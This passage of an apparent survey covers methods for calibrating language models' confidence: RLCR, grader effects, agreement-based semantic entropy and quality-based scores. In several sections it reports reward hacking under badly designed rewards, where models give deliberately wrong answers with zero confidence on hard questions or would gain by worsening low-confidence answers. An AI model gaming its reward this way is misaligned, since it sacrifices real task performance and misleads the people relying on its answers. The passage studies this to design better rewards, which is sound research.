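| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness-only training, and the accuracies were almost equal. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer's vote by its confidence also gave better results than a plain majority vote.

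The model was less well calibrated on other datasets, where its average ECE of 0.21 means that its confidence was typically about 21 percentage points away from its success rate. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. The correctness-only model had a lower ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because its confidence was near 100% on every question and the questions were easy.

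The experiments also showed that an unsafe reward, such as the logarithmic score, does not always cause harm. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07. In an artificial task, a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to guess the next one. With the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer and a confidence of 0 on nearly every question, so its accuracy was 0. With the Brier score, it guessed right 34.4% of the time.

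### When models give up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues found the same failure on realistic data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed and sorted the test questions by difficulty.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Bonus with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
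| Bonus with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The pattern fits the mathematics. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below about 0.65. The doubled Brier penalty lowers this threshold to 0.5, so it affects fewer questions. Under both rewards, the effect is greatest on hard questions. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On HotpotQA with all the evidence present, neither did much damage, which matches what Damani and colleagues saw. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the failure occurs.

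They also compared safe rewards that all have $q = p$ as the best choice but punish mistakes differently. Some penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models trained with the first kind tended to be more overconfident. The proof applies to a model that has fully maximised its reward, but real training stops short of that, so the size of the penalties for near misses still matters.

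### Training the answer and the confidence separately

RLCR uses one reward to train everything the model writes, including its working, answer and confidence percentage. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this damages the answers. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer of the answers it is confident about, but those answers are also more often right, so accuracy falls. This is compatible with the proof that RLCR always rewards a better answer, because the proof concerns the best possible outcome, while Ma and colleagues analyse the steps training takes towards it.

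Their method uses a correctness reward to adjust only the solution and a confidence reward to adjust only the percentage. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, correctness-only training gave 40.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.515 when the model stated its confidence. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.224, but accuracy fell to 32.8%. Separate training gave 41.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.188. The contrast is sharpest on this small set. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems was 57.4% with correctness-only training, 56.5% with RLCR and 60.8% with separate training.

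Other comparisons suggest that the accuracy lost with RLCR depends on the model. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that, compared with correctness-only training, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.0 points with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 with Qwen3-8B and 7.4 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately does not always help. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) also did this in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, and their method had about the same accuracy and ECE as RLCR. Damani and colleagues had tried a version of RLCR that adjusted only the confidence and the analysis before it. This version kept its accuracy but had an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, against 0.03 for standard RLCR.

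Some newer rewards no longer use the chance of a correct answer as the target for confidence. Ma and colleagues compare the stated confidence with a blend of the question's pass rate and the verdict on the single answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With equal weights and a pass rate of 0.75, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, so a model whose confidence could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would minimize its average penalty by stating 0.875 for all of them, even though only 75% are right. The practical benefit of the blend is that a pass rate varies less from one answer to the next than a verdict does. In their tests, removing the verdict from the blend raised the average ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, and removing the pass rate lowered accuracy by about two points.

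Lee and Lee also ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning. They add penalties to the reward when this second number is high for a wrong answer, or when it differs from the answer confidence for a right one. Their method had a lower ECE than RLCR on all three models, on mathematics and on other tasks. But if both penalties have a weight of 1, the expected reward for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is highest when the model gives an answer confidence of 0.4. Lowering confidence improves the calibration of an overconfident model, but a model that fully maximised this reward would be underconfident.

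Models also tend to state only a few different percentages, which is a problem because reinforcement learning can reward a low confidence only if the model sometimes states one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds an earlier stage of training that teaches the model to use a wide range of values. This improved calibration with five reward methods and did not reduce accuracy. Instead of using stated percentages, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the probabilities of a special pair of tokens and trains that number directly against the verdicts. It reports the best accuracy and calibration among the methods it compares on mathematics and code.

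### The chance that the grader says yes

All these methods learn from verdicts, so they teach a model to predict the probability that the grader will accept the answer. This equals the probability of being correct only if the grader is always right. Suppose an answer is correct with probability 0.9, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 42% of correct ones, the rate that Feng and colleagues measured for exact matching. The best confidence to state is then 0.9 × 0.58, or about 0.52. A model that states 0.52 is perfectly calibrated to the grader's verdicts, but it greatly understates the 0.9 probability that its answer is correct.

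Damani and colleagues give an example of this problem, though they don't discuss it. They asked the RLCR model for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and it answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". Exact matching counts the model's answer as wrong, but many readers would accept it, so whether 0.4 is too high or too low depends on the grader.

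The grader may also explain part of the calibration error on other datasets. Training on HotpotQA used exact matching, while a language model graded answers on several of the others, including SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. A model that had learned how often exact matching accepts its answers would need different confidences for a more lenient grader, even if the questions were equally hard. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers because mistakes by the checking program could destabilise training. Tan and colleagues also list grading errors among their work's limitations.

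People can agree on what the grader should accept for numerical answers, but agreeing is harder for explanations. Giving partial credit would change the target from correctness to quality. In the Tay Bridge example, if the model knew only the question, training would teach it to state 0.45 with the strict grader and 0.85 with the lenient one. Both numbers would be calibrated, each to its own grader, and the proof that the Brier score is proper applies to both.

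The grader would also influence what the model writes. Under RLCR, the best expected reward with the strict grader is 0.45², or about 0.20. If leaving out how long the bridge had been open raised the pass rate to 0.70, the best expected reward would rise to 0.49, so training would favour the shorter answer. The lenient grader checks only the cause, so it would give the model no reason to drop or correct that claim. If each grader supplied half of the verdicts, the model would learn to state a confidence of 0.65, which is 0.20 too high for the strict grader and 0.20 too low for the lenient one.

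## The view that confidence should equal agreement among the model's own answers

Confidence trained on a grader's verdicts can only be as good as the grader, and many questions have no grader. Another view avoids the need for one by setting the target at the agreement rate, the share of the model's repeated answers that mean the same as the one given. For the Tay Bridge answer, the target was 0.70, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

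Agreement is an appealing target because anyone can measure it. Measuring it requires no reference answer, so it works even for questions that nobody can answer yet. It also works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities, since it uses only the text of their answers. The target is exactly defined as the probability that a given model, prompt and temperature will produce an answer with a particular meaning, and more samples give a better estimate of that probability.

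Supporters also treat agreement as evidence of correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes the usual reasoning, which is that an uncertain model will give different answers on different runs. Some supporters go further and assume that sampling frequencies reflect the model's beliefs.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The procedure comes from semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It has three steps:

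1. Ask the model the same question several times. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers are often enough.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other. A smaller language model checks both directions, and it reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything.
3. Work out the weight of each group. Kuhn and colleagues added up the token probabilities of the answers in it. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 variant that uses the frequency of each group instead, which requires only counting.

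Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Grouping gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the meanings $m$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_m p(m \mid x)\,\ln p(m \mid x)$$

The entropy over the groups is 0.33 here, whereas treating the three strings separately would give 0.94. Entropy is useful for ranking questions by risk, but it isn't a probability. The agreement view uses the group's share as the confidence, so the confidence in Paris is 0.9.

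The definition is exact only after someone decides which answers count as the same. Three of the repeated answers about the Tay Bridge gave the cause of the collapse as the broken lugs, which held the braces. Grouping them with the answers that gave the bracing as the cause raises agreement from 0.70 to 0.85. If two answers must match on every claim, agreement could be far lower. Mistakes by the model that groups the answers add further error.

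### Estimating agreement without flattering the winner

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, define the target precisely. If $\pi_q(k)$ is the probability that the model's answer to question $q$ has meaning $k$, the target is the probability of the most common meaning:

$$c_q^{\star} = \max_k \pi_q(k)$$

The Sem-ECE framework estimates the agreement among a model's own answers from samples, then calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) by checking whether the most common answer is right.

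The obvious way to estimate agreement is to sample several answers and report the frequency of the most common one. This is too high on average, because an answer can be the most common in a sample partly by chance. Suppose a model gives answers A and B with probability 0.5 each, and we sample it twice. The four equally likely results are AA, AB, BA and BB, with top frequencies of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.75, although neither answer has a probability above 0.5.

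Wang, Xiao and colleagues therefore also study a held-out estimate, which chooses the answer from one batch of samples and measures its frequency in another. In the example, this averages 0.5, the correct value. The estimate is correct on average for the chosen answer, but that answer may not be the model's most common one, so the estimate tends to fall below the target. If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, batches of three give an average of 0.76 for the same-sample estimate and 0.53 for the held-out one. Both errors vanish quickly as samples are added if one answer is clearly ahead. If two answers are nearly tied, halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

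They tested five commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, with 50 answers per question. Besides SimpleQA, they used Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions, and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. The table gives the ECE for all five models combined.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the models | Stated confidence | Same-sample agreement | Held-out agreement |
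|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 23–61% | 0.458 | 0.323 | 0.311 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5–21% | 0.690 | 0.556 | 0.542 |
| PopQA | 39–51% | 0.382 | 0.340 | 0.334 |

Held-out agreement had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. Held-out agreement has only a small advantage over same-sample agreement. Part of that advantage exists because these models' answers agree with each other more often than they are right, so any lower estimate looks better. Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that on some fairly close questions, held-out agreement has a lower ECE than same-sample agreement, but one further from the ECE that the exact target would give.

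The larger problem is that the target is far from accuracy, so more samples wouldn't fix its very poor ECE of 0.542 on Humanity's Last Exam. The paper calls the target "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity" and notes that it can equal 1 for a model that is wrong every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 83.5% on SimpleQA but was right only 48.2% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.203, better than the 0.345 for held-out agreement.

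Someone who holds that confidence should equal agreement could reply that ECE is the wrong test, since it compares confidence with verdicts on correctness, which agreement was never meant to match. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the main reason people want a confidence number, which is to know how likely an answer is to be correct. Testing agreement against correctness still requires a grader.

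### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. These are only a subset of a model's false answers, since a model that has learned a misconception may repeat the same mistake on every run.

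*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested two models on 99 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each question. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.765 against 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.790 against 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures rest on very few mistakes, and three samples allow only four levels of agreement.

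A model can be unanimous on most of its mistakes even when few of its unanimous answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and is unanimous on 900 of those, but also repeats 40 of its 50 mistakes every time. Checking for disagreement would miss 80% of its mistakes, yet its unanimous answers would still be right about 96% of the time. Frontier models come close to this on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that they chose the same option in all five samples on 92% to 97% of the questions in an official test, and that their few mistakes were the same in all five.

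Unanimous answers are much less reliable on harder questions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) gave language models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with the options in different orders. When an ordinary language model chose the same answer every time, it was wrong in 17.8% to 21.5% of cases.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller model had lower agreement and was slightly more accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with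 known versions. The larger model again had higher agreement, but the two models were equally accurate.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, since wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only four of them. But Althoubi found repeated mistakes on free-form mathematics too, and showed that reasoning makes them more common. He used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers were the same. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model.

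Reasoning also made mistakes rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model therefore needs checking less often, but its mistakes are harder to detect from how much its answers agree.

The same pattern appears as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a mistake as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's default answer. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from varying mistakes with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.46. The second result follows largely from the definition,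 since unanimous answers have the lowest possible entropy and no right answer can score lower than a self-consistent mistake.

Drawing more samples from the same model can't reveal a mistake it makes consistently. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9, a thousand samples only measure that preference more precisely. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that such preferences account for nearly all the agreement among wrong answers in the open models it tested. A different model is a better check, though not an independent one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent mistake. But in a small comparison, Ding found that GPT and some Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

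### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be much too low, as it was for the two headache drugs. A model that knows four correct answers and picks one at random is always right, but its agreement is 0.25. That is exactly the probability that the model will give the same answer again, but it is 0.75 below the probability that the answer is right.

Wang, Ni and colleagues found that this effect is worse for larger models on MACE, their benchmark of 12,000 questions with up to six correct answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement was 15.4 percentage points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one. For the 8B version, it was 5.6 points lower. The larger model can give more of the correct answers, so its samples are more spread out, which makes it look less confident.

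Agreement suffers most as a measure of confidence when a test mixes single-answer questions with questions that have several correct answers, as real use would. For the 70B model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.802 on single-answer questions alone. This fell to 0.753 when the test also included questions with two, four and six answers, because low agreement could mean either that the model didn't know the answer or that it had several good ones to choose from.

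Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of all the distinct sampled answers, not just those in the largest group. Suppose a model gives each of four correct drug names a probability of 0.24. After 20 samples it will almost certainly have produced all four, for a total of 0.96. A model that picks at random from a thousand names would produce about 20 different ones with a probability of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.02. Adding up each group's share of the samples wouldn't reveal this difference, because the shares always total 1. When the researchers tried it, the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

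The method modestly raised the AUROC on the full mixture, from 0.753 to 0.767, but it requires token probabilities, which not every interface provides. It also computes one total per question, so a wrong answer that the model gives once in 20 samples gets the same confidence as the right answer it gives the other 19 times. A model that always repeats one mistake still gets high confidence. In addition, MACE contains only short factual answers. Since the probability of any particular long text is tiny, a simple sum would be close to zero for a long explanation even if every sample had the same meaning.

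### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Despite these failures, agreement matches accuracy surprisingly well for some models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Their training applies the logarithmic score to the probability the model gave to the real text.

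Suppose that on questions where a base model's most common meaning has a share of 0.7, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The part of the penalty that depends on this share averages

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the share to 0.6, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, so agreement and accuracy should be close. But the improvement is easy only if the model can tell, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each meaning. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but the model often can't predict the final answer to a long calculation until it has done the work.

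Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is left. They don't prove that training finds every easy improvement, so the explanation also depends on experiments. In more than 650 tests, they sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size. Models with further training were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a fairly small share of the samples.

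The theory gives no guarantee for models that have had further training, which are the ones most people use, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. They compared four confidence signals on long answers, which averaged between 286 and 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset. Only agreement on the final answer was consistently well calibrated. The models' stated percentages and their probabilities that their own answers were true both clustered at a few high values. A method that multiplied confidences along the text gave numbers near zero for everything.

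This seems to conflict with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, since the models in this comparison had all had further training and reasoned before answering. But under the theory, further training can spoil calibration without always doing so. The tasks also differed. Müller and colleagues used arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and for multiple choice the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so only two answers were possible. One of their summary measures, the correlation between agreement and accuracy, can be perfect even when agreement is always higher than accuracy. They also warn that agreement can mislead if a model repeats a mistake, if a question has several valid readings or if answers are grouped incorrectly. Their success with long answers therefore supports using agreement about a final number or option, but doesn't show that the explanation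 leading up to it is correct. For example, 20 essays about the Tay Bridge collapse could agree on the cause while containing different false dates.

Like the pass rate, agreement changes with the temperature. As the temperature nears 0, agreement approaches 1, even on questions the model gets wrong. Reading an agreement of 0.70 as a chance of being right requires graded answers from the same model, at the same temperature and on similar questions. If about 70% of earlier answers with that much agreement were right, agreement is good evidence of the next answer's chance of being right, at least until the questions change. Without those graded answers, 0.70 is an estimate of how often the model would give the same answer again, not of whether the answer is true. That estimate is still useful to a company that wants all its customers to get the same reply.

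## The view that confidence should track how good the answer is

Verdicts of right or wrong suit short answers better than long ones. Suppose a model writes a biography containing 50 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 50 are true is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A grader who rejects any biography with a mistake would reject about 92% of them, and would treat one with two mistakes the same as one with forty. A stated confidence of 8% would be calibrated, but few readers would guess from it that almost everything in the text is true.

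Some researchers want confidence to track an answer's quality on a scale from worthless to perfect. This also covers translations and summaries, which can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. The least demanding version requires only that better answers get higher confidence. Stricter versions require confidence to equal the answer's expected grade, or require a probability for every possible grade.

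### Putting answers in the right order

Tao and colleagues said that free-form answers have no gold standard for confidence, so they aimed only for better answers to get higher confidence than worse ones. Their first attempt used pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. They attached a confidence of 0.9 or 0.1 to each answer and trained a separate model to give higher scores to better answers with 0.9 and worse answers with 0.1. They then used that model's scores as the reward for training Llama-2 7B, a small open model.

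Expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but so did accuracy. A bad answer with low confidence counted as good a match as a good answer with high confidence, as it did in the later experiment in which Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone.

The final method, CONQORD, scores quality and order separately. A model trained on human preferences gives answer $i$ a quality score $s_i$. If $q_i$ is the confidence stated with that answer, its reward is

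$$R_i = s_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} (q_i - q_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

where $j$ runs over the other answers in the training batch and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. Each product is positive if the better answer of the pair has the higher confidence, and negative if it has the lower.

However, this reward doesn't produce a graded confidence. The terms that contain $q_i$ add up to

$$\alpha\, q_i \sum_{j \neq i}(s_i - s_j) = \alpha\, n\, q_i\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

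where $n$ is the number of answers in the batch and $\bar{s}$ is their average quality. This is a straight line in $q_i$, so the best confidence is 1 for any answer above the average and 0 for any answer below it. In a batch with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the answer that scored 6 should get a confidence of 1. In a batch with scores of 6, 8, 9 and 9, the same answer should get 0.

The optimal confidences also don't fully preserve the ranking of the answers, since those that scored 6 and 8 in the first batch both get 1. And the reward depends only on the differences between confidences, so a model gets the same reward for stating 0.1 and 0.2 as for stating 0.8 and 0.9.

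The formula also doesn't fully remove the shortcut. Tao and colleagues used batches of 32 and an $\alpha$ of 0.4. If the other 31 answers have an average confidence of 0.5, each extra point of quality in an answer with a confidence of 0 adds 1 point to the reward but subtracts 0.4 × 31 × 0.5, or 6.2, through the second part. Taken literally, the formula rewards a model for making its low-confidence answers worse.

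In practice, accuracy mostly did not fall. The table shows results from 2024 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. "Before" refers to the confidence the untrained model stated when asked.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.633 | 0.186 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
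| Zephyr 7B | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 42.1% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.338 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 30.5% | 30.1% |

Mistral's ECE of 0.023 is excellent, but the correlation between its confidence and its accuracy is only 0.15. For a perfectly calibrated model, this correlation equals the standard deviation of its confidences divided by that of the verdicts. At 33% accuracy, the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.47, so the standard deviation of the confidences must have been only about 0.07. Mistral had probably learned to state something close to its overall accuracy for nearly every question, so its confidence is little help in deciding which answers to trust.

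The alignment reward is the same at any level, so it can't explain why Mistral settled near one third. Llama-2 13B had the same training, and its confidence stayed about 49 percentage points away from its success rate.

Ranking answers by confidence is still enough for some purposes. Someone with time to check ten answers out of a hundred only needs to know which ten are most doubtful. Tao and colleagues used their trained model's confidence to decide when to look up outside information. Lookups improved accuracy on low-confidence answers but sometimes made high-confidence answers worse.

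*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method that compares only answers to the same question. It penalises the model only if the better answer's confidence does not exceed the worse answer's by a set margin, so this rule does not push every confidence to 0 or 1. The method also compares answers based on a clear image with answers based on a degraded copy, and requires lower confidence when the evidence is worse.

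### The grade an answer can expect

Confidence needs a scale if it is to measure how good an answer is, rather than just which of two answers is better. Wang and Holmes derive one from decision theory in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024). They assume that the user can choose a similarity measure $S(\hat{y}, y)$, which gives the value of receiving answer $\hat{y}$ when $y$ is a correct response. The measure should count only what matters for the task.

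The model's own answers then stand in for the unknown correct response. The confidence in $\hat{y}$ is its average similarity to them:

$$u(x, \hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, S(\hat{y}, y)$$

Ideally, the model gives the answer with the highest value of $u$. It is calibrated if this expected value matches the value that users actually get. In other words, among all answers with an expected value of $v$, the average similarity to the true response $y^*$ should also be $v$:

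$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{y}, y^*) \mid u = v\right] = v$$

The average gap between the two sides is a generalised ECE. If $S$ is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, $u$ is the agreement rate and the test compares agreement with correctness, as before. $S$ can also give partial credit. In the Tay Bridge example, suppose a user values a matching cause at 1 and the closely related broken lugs at 0.5. Of the 20 repeated answers, 14 named the weak cross-bracing, three named the lugs and three named something else. The expected value of the original answer is (14 + 1.5)/20, or 0.775.

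A measure that ignores which supporting facts an answer mentions also solves a problem with grouping long answers by meaning. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of an answer and knows many facts that support it. If the model mentions different facts each time, few of its answers imply one another, so semantic entropy makes it look as uncertain as a model that is guessing.

They tested the approach on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. GPT-4o mini rated how consistent each answer was with the reference, and they estimated $u$ from ten samples. This estimate had lower calibration error than stated percentages or the models' own probabilities that their answers were true, except on TruthfulQA. That exception makes sense because TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every sample. The comparison somewhat favours $u$ because it was the only one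 of the three signals that used the chosen measure.

Translation is a better demonstration, because a translation is rarely just right or wrong. Wang and Holmes had models translate 500 English sentences into Kurdish and 500 into Tamil, and measured quality by textual overlap with a reference translation. The average calibration error was 0.083 for GPT-4o, 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

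A translation may have a low expected grade because the model is weak in the language, or because many wordings are equally good and the reference uses another. More examples help only with the first problem. Wang and Holmes therefore estimated how much the expected grade would improve if the model were given extra examples, which the model itself generated. They used this estimate to choose which sentences to send to a more compute-intensive version of the model that was given 128 example translations instead of four. For the GPT models, this worked better than sending sentences at random. Choosing the sentences with the lowest expected grades didn't always beat random choice.

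The number has a clear meaning once someone has chosen $S$, but it depends on that choice. If the user values the broken lugs at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected value of the Tay Bridge answer rises from 0.775 to 0.835, although neither the answer nor the model has changed.

### Half right for certain, or a coin flip

An expected grade can also hide how uncertain the grade is. Suppose the Brier score penalises a stated confidence $q$ by its squared distance from a grade $s$ between 0 and 1. The expected penalty is

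$$\mathbb{E}\,(q - s)^2 = (q - \mathbb{E}\,s)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s)$$

As with verdicts of right or wrong, the expected penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the average grade. An answer that is certain to be half good has an average grade of 0.5, and so does an answer with an even chance of being perfect or worthless. The best confidence for both is 0.5, although the expected penalty is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

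This problem doesn't arise when an answer can only be right or wrong, because the average score then determines the whole distribution. With partial credit, different distributions can have the same average. An essay that is certainly half good has the same average score as a set of instructions that is equally likely to be perfect or useless, but a reader might happily edit the essay and would want to check the instructions before following them.

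*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* replaces the single confidence number with statements of the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct". If answers are graded from 0 to 5, the model assigns a probability to each of the six grades. The target is also a distribution over the grades, since graders may disagree about the same answer.

| Answer | Probability of grade 0 | Probability of grades between 0 and 1 | Probability of grade 1 | Average grade | Chance of at least 0.8 |
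|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly half good | 0 | 1 (all at 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column helps decide which answers to accept. In one experiment, Llama-2 13B kept a question if it was confident enough that its answer would reach a set grade, and otherwise passed the question to the more expensive GPT-4. A rule like this would always reject the answer that is certainly half good, but might accept the coin flip.

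The paper gets its distributions in two ways. One is to have the model grade its own answer several times, without a reference, and count how often it gives each grade. The other is to sample more answers and count how often each level of similarity to the original occurs. To test the result, it extends ECE to several grades. It computes a separate ECE for each grade, comparing the probability given to that grade with how often it occurs, then averages these errors:

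$$\mathrm{ECE\text{-}M} = \sum_s \Pr(\text{grade} = s)\; \mathrm{ECE}_s$$

The table shows average results for five models. The correlation is between the grade the model expected and the one the answer received.

| Task | ECE-M, similarity | ECE-M, self-grading | Correlation, similarity | Correlation, self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 0.183 | 0.290 | 0.468 | 0.163 |
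| Questions answered by a list | 0.262 | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.219 |
| Explanations for a general reader | 0.249 | 0.312 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| News summaries | 0.645 | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.192 |

Similarity did better on the two factual tasks but very badly on summaries, presumably because two good summaries of an article can differ a lot. Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-3.5 wrote the best answers of the five models but had the worst ECE-M.

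ECE-M can be misleading, though. A method that always put all its probability on the lowest grade scored 0.282 on the ambiguous questions, slightly better than self-grading, with a correlation of 0.007. Under the ECE-M formula, such a forecast scores 0.28 if the six grades are equally common, even though it uses no information about the answer. ECE-M also ignores the distance between grades, so mistaking a 5 for a 4 counts as much as mistaking it for a 0. The paper therefore reports the correlation too.

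Wang and Holmes object that this framework leaves open the similarity measure and the way of combining errors, which makes the results hard to interpret. The paper presents this openness as flexibility. Wang and Holmes's criticism of the error measure is fair, but there is still reason to want a distribution, because a single expected value can't distinguish the coin flip from the half-good answer.

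The paper also acknowledges a more basic assumption, that a target distribution of grades exists. It used GPT-4 to estimate this distribution for three of the four tasks, and it predicts that estimation will become harder for both GPT-4 and human graders as tasks become more subjective.

### A confidence for each claim

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to divide the answer into individual claims and give a confidence for each. A long answer is often partly right, but a single claim, such as the date the bridge fell, is usually either true or false. Confidence in a claim can therefore again mean the chance that it is correct, and readers learn which parts to doubt.

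Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They chose sentences over claims because readers find them natural and no extra model has to split the text. A fact-checking model compared each sentence with web pages or Wikipedia articles and gave it a score $s$. After rescaling both numbers to run from 0 to 1, the reward for a sentence depends on

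$$s \ln q + (1-s)\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest on average when $q$ equals the expected value of $s$. A sentence can still be half right, so the coin-flip problem remains, but on a smaller scale.

With this reward alone, a model could again score well by writing sentences that are certain to be false and giving them a confidence of 0. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informative, well-formatted answers and found that training preserved the answers' length and accuracy.

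The table gives results for Llama-3 8B when it rated sentences in a fixed text. LUQ is an earlier method that samples several answers and compares them. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches the order of the factual scores.

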